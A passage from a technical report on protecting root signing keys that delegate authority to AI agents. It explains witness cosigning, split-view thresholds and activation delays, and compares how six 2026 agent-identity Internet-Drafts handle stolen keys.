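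2. **Commitment.** Each witness picks a fresh secret number vᵢ and computes the point Vᵢ = vᵢ·B. Starting from the bottom, each witness adds its point to those it receives from below and passes the sum up. The authority ends up with the total, V.
3. **Challenge.** The authority hashes V and the statement to get a number c, and sends c down the tree.
4. **Response.** Each witness computes rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, where xᵢ is its private key. The witnesses add up these numbers on the way back to the authority, which gets the total, r.

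The signature is the pair (c, r). To check it, a client adds the witnesses' public keys to get X and computes r·B + c·X. This equals V if everyone responded correctly, so hashing it with the statement must give c again.

Each witness must first prove that it knows its own private key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could subtract another witness's public key from its own and register the result. When a client added the two witnesses' registered keys, the other witness's key would cancel out, and the dishonest witness could sign for both.

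With thousands of witnesses, some will be offline. If one doesn't respond, the authority rebuilds the tree without it, starts the round again and records its absence in the signature. The client leaves that witness's key out of the sum and decides whether enough others signed. So a CoSi signature shows who signed, which a FROST signature does not. A witness in the middle of the tree could falsely report that a witness below it is offline, so the authority can contact the missing witness directly and attach it elsewhere.

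The record of absent witnesses takes little space. If nearly all of 8,192 witnesses sign, the signature is less than 100 bytes long. In the worst case, the authority needs one bit per witness to record who was absent, which brings the signature to about 1,100 bytes. Separate Ed25519 signatures from all 8,192 witnesses would take more than 500,000 bytes.

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, adding a 200-millisecond delay to every round trip between witnesses. According to the paper's abstract, over 8,000 witnesses can sign in under two seconds, but in the detailed results 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average and less than three at most. Either speed is fast enough for a root that signs a few documents a week.

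Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues showed in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* that the signature scheme is unsafe. An attacker who keeps several signing rounds open at once can forge a signature by combining the signers' responses. With 15 open rounds this takes about 2⁶² steps, which a large computing cluster can manage, and with 127 it takes fewer than 2⁴⁵. Their replacement, mBCJ, has a security proof and lets 16,384 signers finish in about two seconds, so large witness groups are still practical.

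### What today's witnesses check

Syta and colleagues wanted witnesses to check the statements they sign whenever a quick automatic check is possible. A witness could reject a timestamp that was hours off, or detect two different programs with the same version number. If a check took too long, the witness could sign to confirm that it had seen the statement, but withhold a second signature that would confirm that it had checked the statement.

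Witnesses in use today do much less. Many follow the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the community cryptography standards project C2SP. Under this protocol, a log requests a cosignature as follows.

1. The log's operator sends the witness the new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
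3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on file.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the top hash must be the same as before.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and returns a cosignature with the current time.

The witness must compare the sizes and save the checkpoint in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave the older checkpoint saved, and the witness would have no record of the newest entries. It could then cosign a different history after the older checkpoint.

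Witnesses under this protocol never receive the log's entries and need to store only one checkpoint per log, so they are cheap to run and one witness can serve logs of any kind. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post from transparency.dev, a project that develops log software, gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses cannot tell whether the firmware is genuine.

According to a 2022 exchange on the Sigsum mailing list, a single cosignature does not rule out a split view. It shows only that nobody has presented one to that witness. The witness's first cosignature on a log proves even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Two cosignatures from the same witness, on a smaller and a larger version of the log, prove that the larger version still contains everything in the smaller one.

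Sigsum is a free transparency-log system that uses what the project calls a variant of witness cosigning. Like the C2SP protocol, it keeps each cosignature separate. Existing witness groups have at most a few dozen members, so they don't need CoSi's compression. Separate signatures also make it easier to move to post-quantum cryptography, as they do for directors' keys. The C2SP protocol recommends the smallest version of ML-DSA, and seven of its signatures take about 17 KB.

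### How many witnesses have to cheat?

Suppose sellers and monitors both require cosignatures from k of n witnesses, and f of the witnesses are dishonest. To keep up a split view, the attacker needs k cosignatures on each version of the log, or 2k in all. An honest witness cosigns at most one of the two versions, while a dishonest one can cosign both. The attacker can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f cosignatures, and the attack works only if

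f ≥ 2k − n

Under a 7-of-10 rule, an attacker needs 14 cosignatures, seven for each of the two versions. Three dishonest witnesses can cosign both versions, but the seven honest ones cosign only one each, so the total is at most 13. The attack succeeds with four dishonest witnesses, because they cosign both versions and the attacker shows each version to three of the six honest witnesses.

If the threshold is half the witnesses or fewer, the attacker may not need any dishonest witnesses. Under a 5-of-10 rule, the attacker can show one version to five honest witnesses and the second version to the remaining five, so both versions get enough cosignatures.

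| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that would halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 8 |
| 11 of 15 | 7 | 5 |

Syta and colleagues give a general rule for balancing the two risks. To tolerate f faulty witnesses, a log should have 3f + 1 witnesses, and verifiers should require 2f + 1 cosignatures. For example, a log that tolerates three faulty witnesses needs 10 witnesses, and verifiers should require cosignatures from 7 of them.

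The 8-of-15 row comes from a rule Rasmus Dahlberg proposed in January 2025 for a Sigsum log, using 15 witness devices that the transparency.dev project had handed out. Niels Möller replied that an attacker who had compromised the log would then need just one of the devices. If each key has a 5% chance of being compromised, as in the report's earlier illustration, the chance that at least one of 15 is compromised is 0.54, while the chance that at least four of ten are is 0.001. Möller still considered the rule a reasonable start. The easiest way to attack the devices was probably through their software updates, and a bad update could compromise all 15 as easily as one. No threshold would help in that case, as with the shared flaw in Chainflip's validators.

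Dahlberg answered that the proposal was a rule for users, and that monitors could have a different one. Monitors can tolerate a stricter rule, which makes an attack harder. If sellers require kₛ cosignatures and monitors require kₘ, the attacker needs kₛ + kₘ − n dishonest witnesses. With ten witnesses, the attacker needs six if sellers require seven and monitors require nine, compared with four if both require seven. However, the stricter monitor will raise more false alarms when witnesses are offline. The C2SP protocol notes that monitors may need more cosignatures than other users, but its section on how monitors should get them is still marked as unfinished.

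A witness can also count as dishonest by accident. If its operator restores an old backup after a disk failure, the witness loses its record of the checkpoints it cosigned after that backup and may cosign a checkpoint that conflicts with them.

### Recorded, shared, legitimate

A seller that receives a delegation with an inclusion proof and seven cosignatures cannot conclude from these alone that the delegation is in order. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns against running only some of the necessary checks and believing that everything has been verified. The strength of this evidence differs across three claims.

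| Claim | What supports it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The delegation is recorded in the log | An inclusion proof and a cosigned checkpoint | At least one of the cosigning witnesses is honest |
| Everyone sees the same history | Cosignatures from k of n witnesses | Fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest, and monitors apply a rule at least as strict |
| The delegation is legitimate | Nothing in the log | Somebody who knows what the company intended reads the entry and objects if it is wrong |

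Since witnesses receive only hashes, a dishonest operator can put a false delegation in the log, get the checkpoint cosigned and refuse to give the entry to monitors. A monitor can detect that an entry is missing, because it can't recompute the top hash without it, but it can't tell what it contains. The company should treat a missing entry as an attack. Mirrors, which are witnesses that also store and publish the entries, solve this problem. The post *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* explains that mirrors also make a split view easier to discover, because each mirror is locked to one version of the log and serves that version's entries to monitors.

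A monitor can also see the right history too late. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attacker who cannot split the log but controls everyone that a monitor talks to. The attacker adds a false entry and keeps giving the monitor older, properly cosigned checkpoints, so that the log seems to have stopped growing. The attacker can defeat a 72-hour activation delay by keeping this up for three days. Each cosignature includes the time, so a monitor can limit the attacker's gain to at most an hour by raising an alarm whenever its newest cosigned checkpoint is more than an hour old.

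Sellers can use the same timestamps to enforce the activation delay, by requiring a checkpoint that contains the delegation and has k cosignatures at least 72 hours old. Honest witnesses do not backdate, so a thief would need k dishonest witnesses to shorten the wait, or seven under a 7-of-10 rule. A thief with only four dishonest witnesses could still create a split view and wait out the 72 hours there in secret. The seller also needs a recent checkpoint to check for cancellations.

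In the DigiNotar case, witnesses could not have known that Google had not asked for the google.com certificate. Google would have known, but only if it was watching. Syta and colleagues say that with certificates in general, often only the authority can tell whether a key belongs to a name.

Witnesses of a root log could check more than witnesses of a general-purpose log, since the entries are few and follow fixed rules. For example, they could refuse to cosign a checkpoint if a new delegation lacked three directors' signatures. A newer version of C2SP's cosignature format, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, lets cosigners make additional statements about checks like this. But a delegation would still pass this check if a false approval page had deceived the three directors into signing it, as happened to Bybit's signers. Only somebody who compares the entry with what the company decided can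 catch the deception.

### Orders to sign in secret

Cosigning also limits what a government can do secretly with someone else's root key. Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, made this argument in Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a blog post about the 2016 dispute over a locked iPhone. The order to Apple was public, but Ford was concerned that the next one might not be. A government could order a company to sign a special version of its software, forbid it to tell anyone and install the software on one person's phone. Keeping the key in a hardware module doesn't prevent this, because the company operates the module.

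Ford argued that ordinary transparency logs were too weak against such an order. Under the rules for web certificates at the time, a government could get Chrome to accept a false certificate by compelling one certificate authority and two log operators. If it also kept the victim's device offline, nobody would find out.

With cosigning, the phone would reject the special version unless witnesses in several countries had cosigned it, so the company would have to show it to them. They might not recognise a backdoor, but they would see two different programs labelled "version 11.2.1". If the company gave the special version its own number, they would see a signed version that hardly anyone had received. Either discovery would attract security researchers' attention. Witnesses would still cosign a version with a backdoor if everyone received it, but the backdoor would be open to inspection for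 as long as it existed.

For an agent root, the equivalent is a secret order to sign a delegation for a government's own agent, perhaps one that can read customer records. Sellers would refuse the delegation until it had been in the public log for 72 hours. The company's directors might be forbidden to comment or to cancel it, but customers and the press could read the log entry. If the witnesses receive only hashes, as most now do, the public can read the entry only if monitors or mirrors obtain it.

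A government can compel witnesses too. Under a 7-of-10 rule, the bound means it has to compel four of them to create a split view, besides the log's operator and three directors. If no country has more than three witnesses, no government can do this alone. A government would also have to silence four witnesses to halt the log, so the same placement protects against both. Syta and colleagues suggest that verifiers require enough cosignatures from each of several regions. As with directors, cooperating governments or a shared software supplier can still defeat this protection.

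Witnesses in the United States may also have a legal defence against an order to support a split view. Freedom to Tinker (2016), a technology-policy blog, summarises a brief in the Apple case which argued that the First Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone to sign a statement they do not believe. That argument would apply well here, because the witness's second cosignature would vouch for a history it knew to conflict with the one it had already cosigned. An order to cosign a log that had grown consistently would not require a false statement. The government dropped the case before the court ruled on the argument, and the argument would not help witnesses in other countries.

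Witnesses could also threaten to stop signing unless the company pays them. Syta and colleagues would let a device accept an update with few or no cosignatures if its owner unlocks it and starts the installation by hand. They expect this fallback to make extortion pointless. A similar fallback would be risky for sellers of goods, because a thief could phone a seller's staff, claim the witnesses were down and ask for a manual exception. As one exception, sellers can safely honour a properly signed revocation without any cosignatures, because a revocation can't grant authority to anyone.

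### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Software publishers already use cosigned logs to announce releases. Sigsum's tools include ready-made rules that specify which logs and witnesses a verifier should trust (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). The first set meant for real use lists two logs and three witnesses. The file-encryption tool age uses this set to let users verify its releases.

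Three companies run the three witnesses, but all three companies have the same parent. Rudberg acknowledges this weakness and expects later sets to add more independent witnesses. A verifier that counts keys can't detect the shared parent, so the independence of the witnesses depends on who chose them.

The network of 15 ArmoredWitness devices has a similar limitation. Their hardware and software are open, and volunteers around the world look after them, but one Google team, TrustFabric, is behind them all, and transparency.dev says the network needs more independent operators.

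Other operators were still preparing in 2026. Transparency.dev's list of TrustFabric's newer witnesses included development versions that carried a warning not to rely on them for any reason. The network operator IPng reported in *Certificate Transparency* that its staging witness had handled 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs in tests, but its production witness had no launch date. The software company Geomys runs a staging witness that has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and does not page anyone when it fails, according to its page *The Navigli Staging Witness*. A company that wanted ten dependable, unrelated witnesses for its root would have had trouble finding them.

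Large organisations will have a commercial reason to run cosigners around the clock if browsers adopt *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard for web certificates by engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys. The design reverses the usual order of issuing and logging. A certificate authority first adds the certificate to its own log and then asks cosigners to confirm that the log has only grown. The cosignatures and an inclusion proof become part of the certificate, so a certificate can't exist outside the log. The evidence so far is limited because an experiment by Cloudflare and Chrome used only certificates without signatures, so it had no outside witnesses or mirrors.

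Witnesses also retire, which causes a problem that mchack-work, a developer at the hardware-key maker Tillitis, describes in *Handle historical Sigsum policies*. Tillitis stores a proof with each device it makes. If a witness shuts down and Tillitis drops it from the rule, verification will fail for a customer who buys an older device, although nothing is wrong with the device. If Tillitis keeps the old witness in the rule, its software continues to trust a key that may be unguarded.

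A delegation that lasts a year could have the same problem. While its log is running, the company can solve this by asking the current witnesses to cosign a new checkpoint and giving sellers a fresh inclusion proof. It should do this at least 72 hours before sellers drop the old witness, so that the new cosignatures are old enough by then to satisfy the delay.

Someone also has to decide which witnesses count. If the company lists them in its root file, a thief with three directors' keys can publish a new file that lists ten witnesses the thief controls. Sellers should therefore require the old witnesses to cosign any new list, and should wait the full 72 hours before using it. Letting anyone become a witness is no safer, because an attacker could enrol enough fake witnesses to meet the threshold, as Syta and colleagues point out.

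## Which safeguards do agent protocols require today?

Agent protocols have adopted few of the safeguards that protect software updates, the DNS and web certificates. Of the six protocols compared here, all published or revised in 2026, none requires a delay before new authority takes effect, and none requires more than one key to sign for the root. Only one, *The Agent Record* (2026), requires verifiers to report a weaker result when no witness has cosigned.

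### Drafts, and the word MUST

All six exist as Internet-Drafts, which are proposals by individuals, not standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it lapses after six months unless its author replaces it. *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* (Burls, 2026) distinguishes its proposal from 13 others on agent identity and related records. One of the 13 is a log for agent identities, described in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026). Hood's draft reached its expiry date on 27 November.

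In such drafts, the capitalized word MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and MAY marks an option. But a MUST makes a safeguard a protocol feature only if it tells the verifier to refuse something. Hood writes that log operators MUST protect their signing key with hardware security modules and formal key ceremonies, but no seller can check whether they do. In the same draft, verifiers MUST check that an agent's founding document is in the log, which a seller's software can do every time.

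### HDP: two people, one key

HDP, Dalugoda's protocol for recording which human authorised an agent's task, has no rule for what happens after someone steals the signing key and leaves that problem to operators.

HDP lets two people approve a task, one after the other. Director A issues a token, and director B issues a second token that names the first as its parent. The seller checks both signatures and confirms that the tokens are linked and belong to the same session. An auditor then has a separate signed document from each director.

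However, none of HDP's seven verification steps checks how many people should have signed, so a thief with A's key can send A's token alone and it will pass. The parent field doesn't prove joint approval either, because HDP also uses it when a new token replaces an old one, for example to widen an agent's permissions. To enforce joint approval, the seller would need a rule from outside HDP requiring two tokens for this company's orders.

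The two directors also need separate keys. In HDP, an issuer signs the token, which names the person who gave permission. If the company's server signs both directors' tokens with one key, anyone who steals that key can forge both tokens.

Dalugoda plans to use threshold signatures in version 0.2 so that m of n people can approve at the same time instead of taking turns. But if the result looks like an ordinary signature, as it does with FROST, the seller still won't be able to tell whether it came from three directors or one laptop.

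HDP limits the damage from a stolen token quite well, because tokens last 24 hours by default and each works only in the session it names. But a thief with the signing key can keep issuing new tokens and can set later expiry dates. The session rule still helps a little, since the thief needs a session identifier that the seller currently expects. HDP has no revocation registry, and its method for changing keys is designed for keys that haven't been stolen. The seller keeps accepting the old key until every token signed with it has expired, so a thief who has that key can keep signing tokens until then.

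### Who can revoke after a user's key is stolen?

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) addresses the risk that the company operating an agent won't follow the user's wishes. The user signs a receipt that lists what the agent may do and for how long. The receipt includes a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent, so the operator can't change them unnoticed. It goes into an append-only log with a timestamp from an independent authority, and the agent may not act until the log has confirmed the entry.

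These rules would help after a theft, because the thief's receipts would leave a public trace and the thief could not backdate them. But the agent can start as soon as the log confirms the receipt, which leaves the user no time to prevent the fraud.

If a thief copies the user's only signing key, Nelson tells the user to revoke every active receipt signed with it and reissue them under a new key. Who can sign those revocations depends on what the user still has.

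- **The owner still has the key.** The owner can revoke the thief's receipts, because a revocation needs the same key as the receipt. The thief can revoke the owner's receipts in the same way.
- **The thief took the only copy.** The owner can't sign anything. This is more likely if the owner followed the draft's advice to use a hardware device that never releases its key.

Elsewhere, the draft also lets the operator and any platform authority it has designated revoke receipts. The user's identity provider can trigger a revocation by reporting a password change or an ended session. An owner without the key therefore depends on others to revoke receipts, chiefly the operator, even though the protocol was meant to make users less dependent on the operator.

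A larger gap is that the owner can revoke individual receipts but not the key that signs them. The draft sets out 15 checks for a verifier, who first looks up the receipt's identifier in the revocation registry and then verifies the signature with the public key written in the receipt. None of the checks tests whether the owner has retired that key, so even if the owner revokes all the old receipts in time, the thief can sign a new one and it will pass. Nelson recommends changing keys at least every 90 days and publishing each change in the log, but no check requires the verifier to read those entries.

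If the seller takes the public key from the receipt, an attacker can forge a receipt without stealing a key. The attacker generates a new key pair, signs a receipt with it and encloses the matching public key. The seller is safe only if it already knows the user's real key. *The Agent Record* has an explicit rule for this, described below, and Burls warns that a verifier gains no security from a key that arrives with the credential.

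The log requirement has a similar gap. The draft forbids the agent from acting until the log confirms the receipt, but none of the 15 checks verifies the proof that the receipt is in the log. Software that implemented only those checks would accept a receipt that the thief had never published.

The developers' prototype implements all 15 checks and passes 1,305 tests. This is evidence that the design can run, but testing those checks will not reveal whether another is missing.

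### Why a parent's signature cannot protect the root

A thief with a stolen agent key can also lie about which agent delegated authority to it. Suppose the thief takes the sub-agent's key and writes a record saying that the payroll agent, rather than the purchasing agent, delegated to it. The record looks genuine if only the sub-agent, the child in this link, has to sign it. If the parent must sign too, the thief also needs the payroll agent's key. In a 2026 comparison of delegation records, only a graph in which the parent cosigned each link resisted false parent claims after a child's key was stolen.

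Nelson defines an optional field for the parent's signature, which ties a sub-agent's receipt to its parent receipt. The verifier checks this signature only if it is present. As the algorithm stands, someone who finds a suitable parent receipt in the public log could write a narrower receipt under it, sign the new receipt with any key and leave out the parent's signature.

Making the field compulsory would fix this for sub-agents but not for the root, which has no parent to sign for it. A thief with the root key can also make the signature that protects the rest of the chain. The root therefore needs a safeguard from outside the chain, such as other directors' keys, a waiting period or a witness.

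### MTAC: a witness that sellers need not check

In MTAC, a certificate authority collects a batch of agent credentials, builds a Merkle tree from them and signs the top hash with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA. Each agent receives its credential with an inclusion proof. A witness cosigns each batch with a separate key, so someone who steals only the authority's key can't forge a batch that a seller who checks both signatures would accept.

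Burls states that this witness does not prevent split views. Preventing them would require a witness run by someone else and a way for outsiders to list the log's entries, and the draft specifies neither. One company may run both the authority and the witness, and an intruder in its network might then reach both keys.

The seller also doesn't have to check the cosignature. In the main verification procedure, the seller decodes the credential, hashes it, follows the inclusion proof, compares the result with the signed top hash and verifies the authority's signature. The seller may also demand a witness check. Otherwise, a company that had never used a witness could send a credential that passes, so the cosignature is an operational practice.

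When Burls published the draft in July 2026, the published verifier, version 0.1.3, checked the authority's signature and the inclusion proof but not the witness's cosignature. A seller who wanted to check the cosignature would have had to write the code. The developers had added that check only to the issuer's own tools, although the witness was supposed to guard against misuse of the issuer's key. Burls expects a later release to add the check to the verifier.

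The cosignature could not support an activation delay either. An MTAC witness signs the date the log put on the batch, and the draft doesn't require it to compare that date with its own clock. A thief with the authority's key could date a batch to last week and ask the witness to cosign it today. The C2SP witnesses described earlier add the current time themselves, so sellers can use their cosignatures to measure 72 hours.

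### The Agent Record: four verdicts

*The Agent Record* describes a registry that keeps an append-only log of events for each agent, including every change to the agent's keys. In its current deployment, the registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes. Witnesses cosign the checkpoints and publish their cosignatures in a place the registry cannot write to. A verifier must then reach one of four verdicts.

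| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs are valid, and a witness that the verifier chose in advance has confirmed that the log grew consistently |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | All proofs are valid under a registry key that the verifier already had, but no chosen witness has cosigned |
| Unanchored | All proofs are valid, but every key came from the record being checked |
| Diverged | A proof failed, a key did not match, or a witness objected |

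A verifier MUST NOT report an unwitnessed record as fully verified. This is the strictest witness rule in the six drafts, but it only governs what the verifier reports. A seller can still ship goods when a record isn't reported as fully verified, and the witnesses then give it no protection.

One cosignature is enough for the top verdict. By the formula for split views, f ≥ 2k − n, requiring one of two witnesses gives f = 0, so an attacker who controls the registry could show one history to the witness that the seller trusts and another to the witness that the company's monitor trusts, even if both witnesses are honest. The draft's claim that a rewritten log is detectable unless every witness colludes holds if somebody compares what the witnesses saw, but the seller may already have shipped the laptops by then.

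Much of the draft's detail comes from mistakes in its own software. Within a day, two outside reviewers had each found a case where the verifier checked a signature against a key supplied by the record being tested. The developers then found the same fault in their instructions for running the program. They also found that an attacker could forge proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries. Some programming languages cut a number down to 32 bits when halving it with a bit shift, so a log size of 2³² + 1 became 1 and the program stopped before it had checked everything.

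Three of the resulting rules concern witnesses. A verifier may not give the top verdict based on a witness's first look at a log, since the witness had nothing to compare it with. The verifier must treat a witness's recorded refusal as evidence against the log. Refusals and cosignatures have almost the same format, so carelessly written software could count a refusal as support. A witness may not check the registry's signature with a key that the registry sent in the same message.

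These faults make it worth checking whether working code enforces a rule and whether anyone outside the project has tested it. The registry serves a community of more than 600 AI agents, and the project has published a verifier and a witness program. Nobody outside the project had built a verifier from the text when the August draft appeared.

*The Agent Record* requires the registry to record who holds each key and how, with labels such as "hsm" for a hardware security module or "threshold(k,n)" for a split key. The verifier must show this label next to its result. A seller can therefore see that a company says it uses a 3-of-5 key but can't check whether that is true, because a company with its whole key on one laptop could register the same label.

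The rules for lost keys are firmer. An agent that loses every key can recover its identity only through a method that it logged before the loss, such as an offline key or a set of threshold keys. Otherwise, the registry MUST NOT attach a new key to the old identity. This stops a thief from taking over an identity by persuading the registry's staff to "recover" it, but it also prevents an honest owner who did not prepare from recovering theirs.

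### AGTP-LOG: a witness protocol still to come

In Hood's design, a governance platform is the organisation that creates agents' identities. Each platform also runs its own log and signs the entries. An agent cannot tamper with its own history because it does not have the platform's key, but a thief with that key can create identities, sign records and run the log. Hood lists the results as false agents, refused entries, backdated records and split views.

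The draft proposes witnesses as the remedy but leaves most of the details to a later version. A platform MAY invite a witness, and a verifier MAY insist on one. The draft says that anyone who needs protection from a compromised platform SHOULD require cosignatures once a future version defines how witnesses work, so there is no standard way to follow that advice yet. The draft also postpones the rules for changing the platform's key, which Hood calls "the root of all trust".

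Even the basic logging rule needs repair, because it is circular. A new agent's log entry must contain the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its founding document. But the platform can't compute the identifier until that document includes the log's receipt, which the log issues only after it receives the entry.

A stronger arrangement may already exist in software. Burls describes CIRISVerify, an open-source system for AI agents that has m of n separately keyed witnesses cosign its log to detect split views. The log records checks of agents' licences, so the system would need adapting to protect delegations from a root.

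### IPP: a founding key with little to protect

*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) describes the most elaborate key ceremony in these drafts. Haberkamp generated a "founding key" on a computer that had never been connected to a network, signed one statement with it, printed the private key on two sheets of paper and put them in fireproof storage. Haberkamp then deleted every digital copy of the key and retired the computer. Every token must include the resulting seal, and verifiers must reject tokens without it.

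A key that signs only once is hard to steal through a website or an employee's mistake. But the seal identifies only the protocol's specification and its author, not whether a company authorised an agent. It is also the same in every token, so a thief can copy it from a real one. The authority to spend money comes from the principal's own key, and IPP requires only one signature for that. The draft's instruction for a stolen principal key is to immediately revoke every token signed with it.

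As with Nelson's receipts, the founding key raises the question of what happens if it leaks. Haberkamp's draft requires a signed notice on the protocol's website and a ceremony for a successor key, but it does not say which key signs the notice. A signature from the old key would no longer prove anything, and verifiers would have no reason yet to trust a new one.

### Two-person rules for actions

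Some drafts require a second person's approval for an agent's actions, but not for the root. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) has each agent carry a signed contract that can include a "four eyes" threshold. In Larsson's example, an agent that handles invoices needs two authorisations for any decision above 10,000, and they must come from different branches of the organisation. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone more senior. It is never approved by default, unlike a decision under an activation delay, which takes effect if nobody objects.

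*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) similarly forbids whoever initiates an action from approving it, and lets each approval work only once. It uses formal models to check that the protocol follows these rules, but such models cannot establish that two accounts belong to different people.

These rules would stop a misbehaving agent, or a thief with one agent's key, from making a large payment alone. They help less against a thief who controls the key that sets the rules. Larsson proposes a root registry at the top of the hierarchy, run as a public good with a stewardship council. Sellers can check that the council is protecting a root key only if its members sign separately and the sellers count the signatures.

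### Settings that a thief can change

Several drafts put security settings inside the document that the root key signs. The narrowing rule stops a thief who has a key lower in the chain from loosening these settings, but a thief who has the root key can sign a new document with different ones.

The IPP draft requires agents to check a revocation registry before acting, by default every five seconds, and to stop if they can't reach it. But the token contains the registry's address and the interval between checks, and can also allow a grace period for working offline. A thief with the principal's key can therefore forge a token that lists a registry that will never report it as revoked, or that allows ten years of offline use. The draft includes no instruction for verifiers to compare the address with one they already trust.

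Nelson lets verifiers skip the revocation check when they are offline, unless the signer has prohibited this in the receipt. Receipts omit the prohibition by default. In Larsson's design, a certificate authority signs each agent's contract, so anyone who stole the authority's key could raise the threshold for four-eyes approval from 10,000 to 10 million.

The Update Framework requires a new root file to have enough signatures under the rules of the file the verifier already has, as well as under its own, so a thief gains nothing by writing a lower threshold into the new file. The same approach would work for any of these settings. For example, a seller could store the address of a company's revocation registry when the two first do business, and accept a new address only if the change meets the rules the seller already has.

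### The six protocols compared

The table covers protection of the root key, or of whichever key has the same role in each protocol.

| Protocol | Multiple signatures | Activation delay | Witnesses | Does working code check them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalugoda's HDP | Planned for version 0.2; two people can chain tokens now | Absent | Absent | No |
| Nelson's receipts | Absent | Absent | SHOULD send log summaries to an independently monitored log | No, none of the 15 checks covers this |
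| Burls's MTAC | Absent | Absent | One cosigns each batch; sellers may check | Only the issuer's tools in July 2026 |
| *The Agent Record* | MUST disclose how the key is held; no proof | Absent | MUST for the top verdict | Yes, in the project's own verifier |
| Hood's AGTP-LOG | Absent | Absent | MAY; protocol not yet written | No |
| Haberkamp's IPP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nothing to check |

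The empty column for delays is surprising, because several of the parts already exist. Nelson's receipts have a timestamp that the signer cannot set and a public log where people could look for forgeries. The draft also recommends a minimum interval between requests for a user's approval, so that an operator can't wear the user down with prompts. Verifiers could refuse a new root receipt until its timestamp is 72 hours old. That would require one more check and a way to cancel the receipt that does not depend on the stolen key.

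### Should a protocol deal with stolen keys at all?

Dalugoda's position has a sound basis. Every digital signature rests on the assumption that only the owner has the private key. A protocol's designer can prove what follows from that assumption, but can't make people protect their keys. Operators can also improve their key storage without anyone's permission. For example, moving a key from a server to a hardware module makes a company safer immediately, whatever software its sellers use.

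Leaving out root protection also keeps a protocol simple. An HDP verifier needs a 32-byte public key, a session identifier and the time. It can check a chain of ten agents in less than two milliseconds without a network connection, so HDP can work in a factory or on a ship. A protocol that depends on a log or registry must specify what happens when that service fails. Nelson and Haberkamp both tell agents to stop, though IPP allows a stated grace period. Stopping is the safe choice, but it lets an attacker who can take the service offline halt everyone's agents.

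Many users don't need the extra protection. Someone who lets an assistant read a calendar for a day has no board of five directors to sign the key and would not wait 72 hours for it to activate. Public logs could also let competitors read the spending limits of a company's purchasing agent.

The argument on the other side is that the seller may bear the loss. In the laptop example, the seller ships €900,000 of goods because the signature is valid, and may never be paid if the company disowns the order. The seller can't inspect the company's vault, and the company may have little reason to spend money on protecting its sellers. But the seller can check for itself that there are separate signatures, a delay and cosignatures. Even large organisations with strong reasons to protect a signing key have lost one, as Microsoft and Coupang did.

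After a key is stolen, sellers also need to agree on who may revoke it, which signatures still count, and how the owner proves a claim to a replacement. Even a careful operator can't settle these questions alone, and if each seller sets its own rules, the operator will have to negotiate with hundreds of them during an emergency. *The Agent Record* shows that a protocol can answer some of these questions. Its witnessed log records whether a signature came before or after a revocation, and its recovery rule determines who can claim a lost identity. The draft says the period between theft and revocation "cannot be closed, only bounded", but limiting it is still useful.

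The argument for simplicity is also weaker than it seems for root decisions. Seven Ed25519 cosignatures take up 448 bytes, and an inclusion proof from a log of 20 million entries takes up at most 800, while an HDP token with ten agents is already 4 to 8 KB. A seller can check both the cosignatures and the proof offline, but needs a connection to learn of recent cancellations. Since a root may sign only a hundred documents a year, the seller could fetch cancellations once a day and still check each order offline.

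On balance, operators should be responsible for storing keys, and the protocol should limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. Dalugoda's own plan for m-of-n approval supports this division, since one stolen key would not be enough if verifiers could enforce the plan. These protections need not apply to every user. Nelson already defines two levels of compliance for a different safeguard, a hardware-backed check that the operator has not swapped the AI model. Verifiers reject receipts without that evidence only where the stricter level applies. Root protection could work the same way, with no extra rules for a calendar assistant and all three safeguards for an agent that can spend €2 million. The seller, rather than whoever holds the root key, would have to choose the level, because a thief with the key would choose the lower one.

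Adding such a level later would be harder than including it from the start. Once thousands of sellers accept delegations with a single signature and no waiting period, a thief with the root key can keep signing in that format until they stop accepting it, even after a safer format is introduced.

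## Which protections depend on the people who run the root?

A seller that enforces all three safeguards still learns little about the people behind the keys. Suppose it receives a delegation with three directors' signatures, seven witness cosignatures and proof that the delegation has been public for 72 hours. The delegation could come from a company whose directors keep their keys on separate devices, read every document before signing it and pay somebody to read the log each day. The seller could receive exactly the same bytes from a company whose finance director keeps all five keys on one laptop, signs without reading and never looks at the log.

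Separate hardware, independent signers, careful reading and regular monitoring depend on the operators, unless the protocol can require evidence of them. The operators of the DNS root have worked largely in public since 2010, so their records show in unusual detail how such practices work and how they fail.

### A DNS root key ceremony

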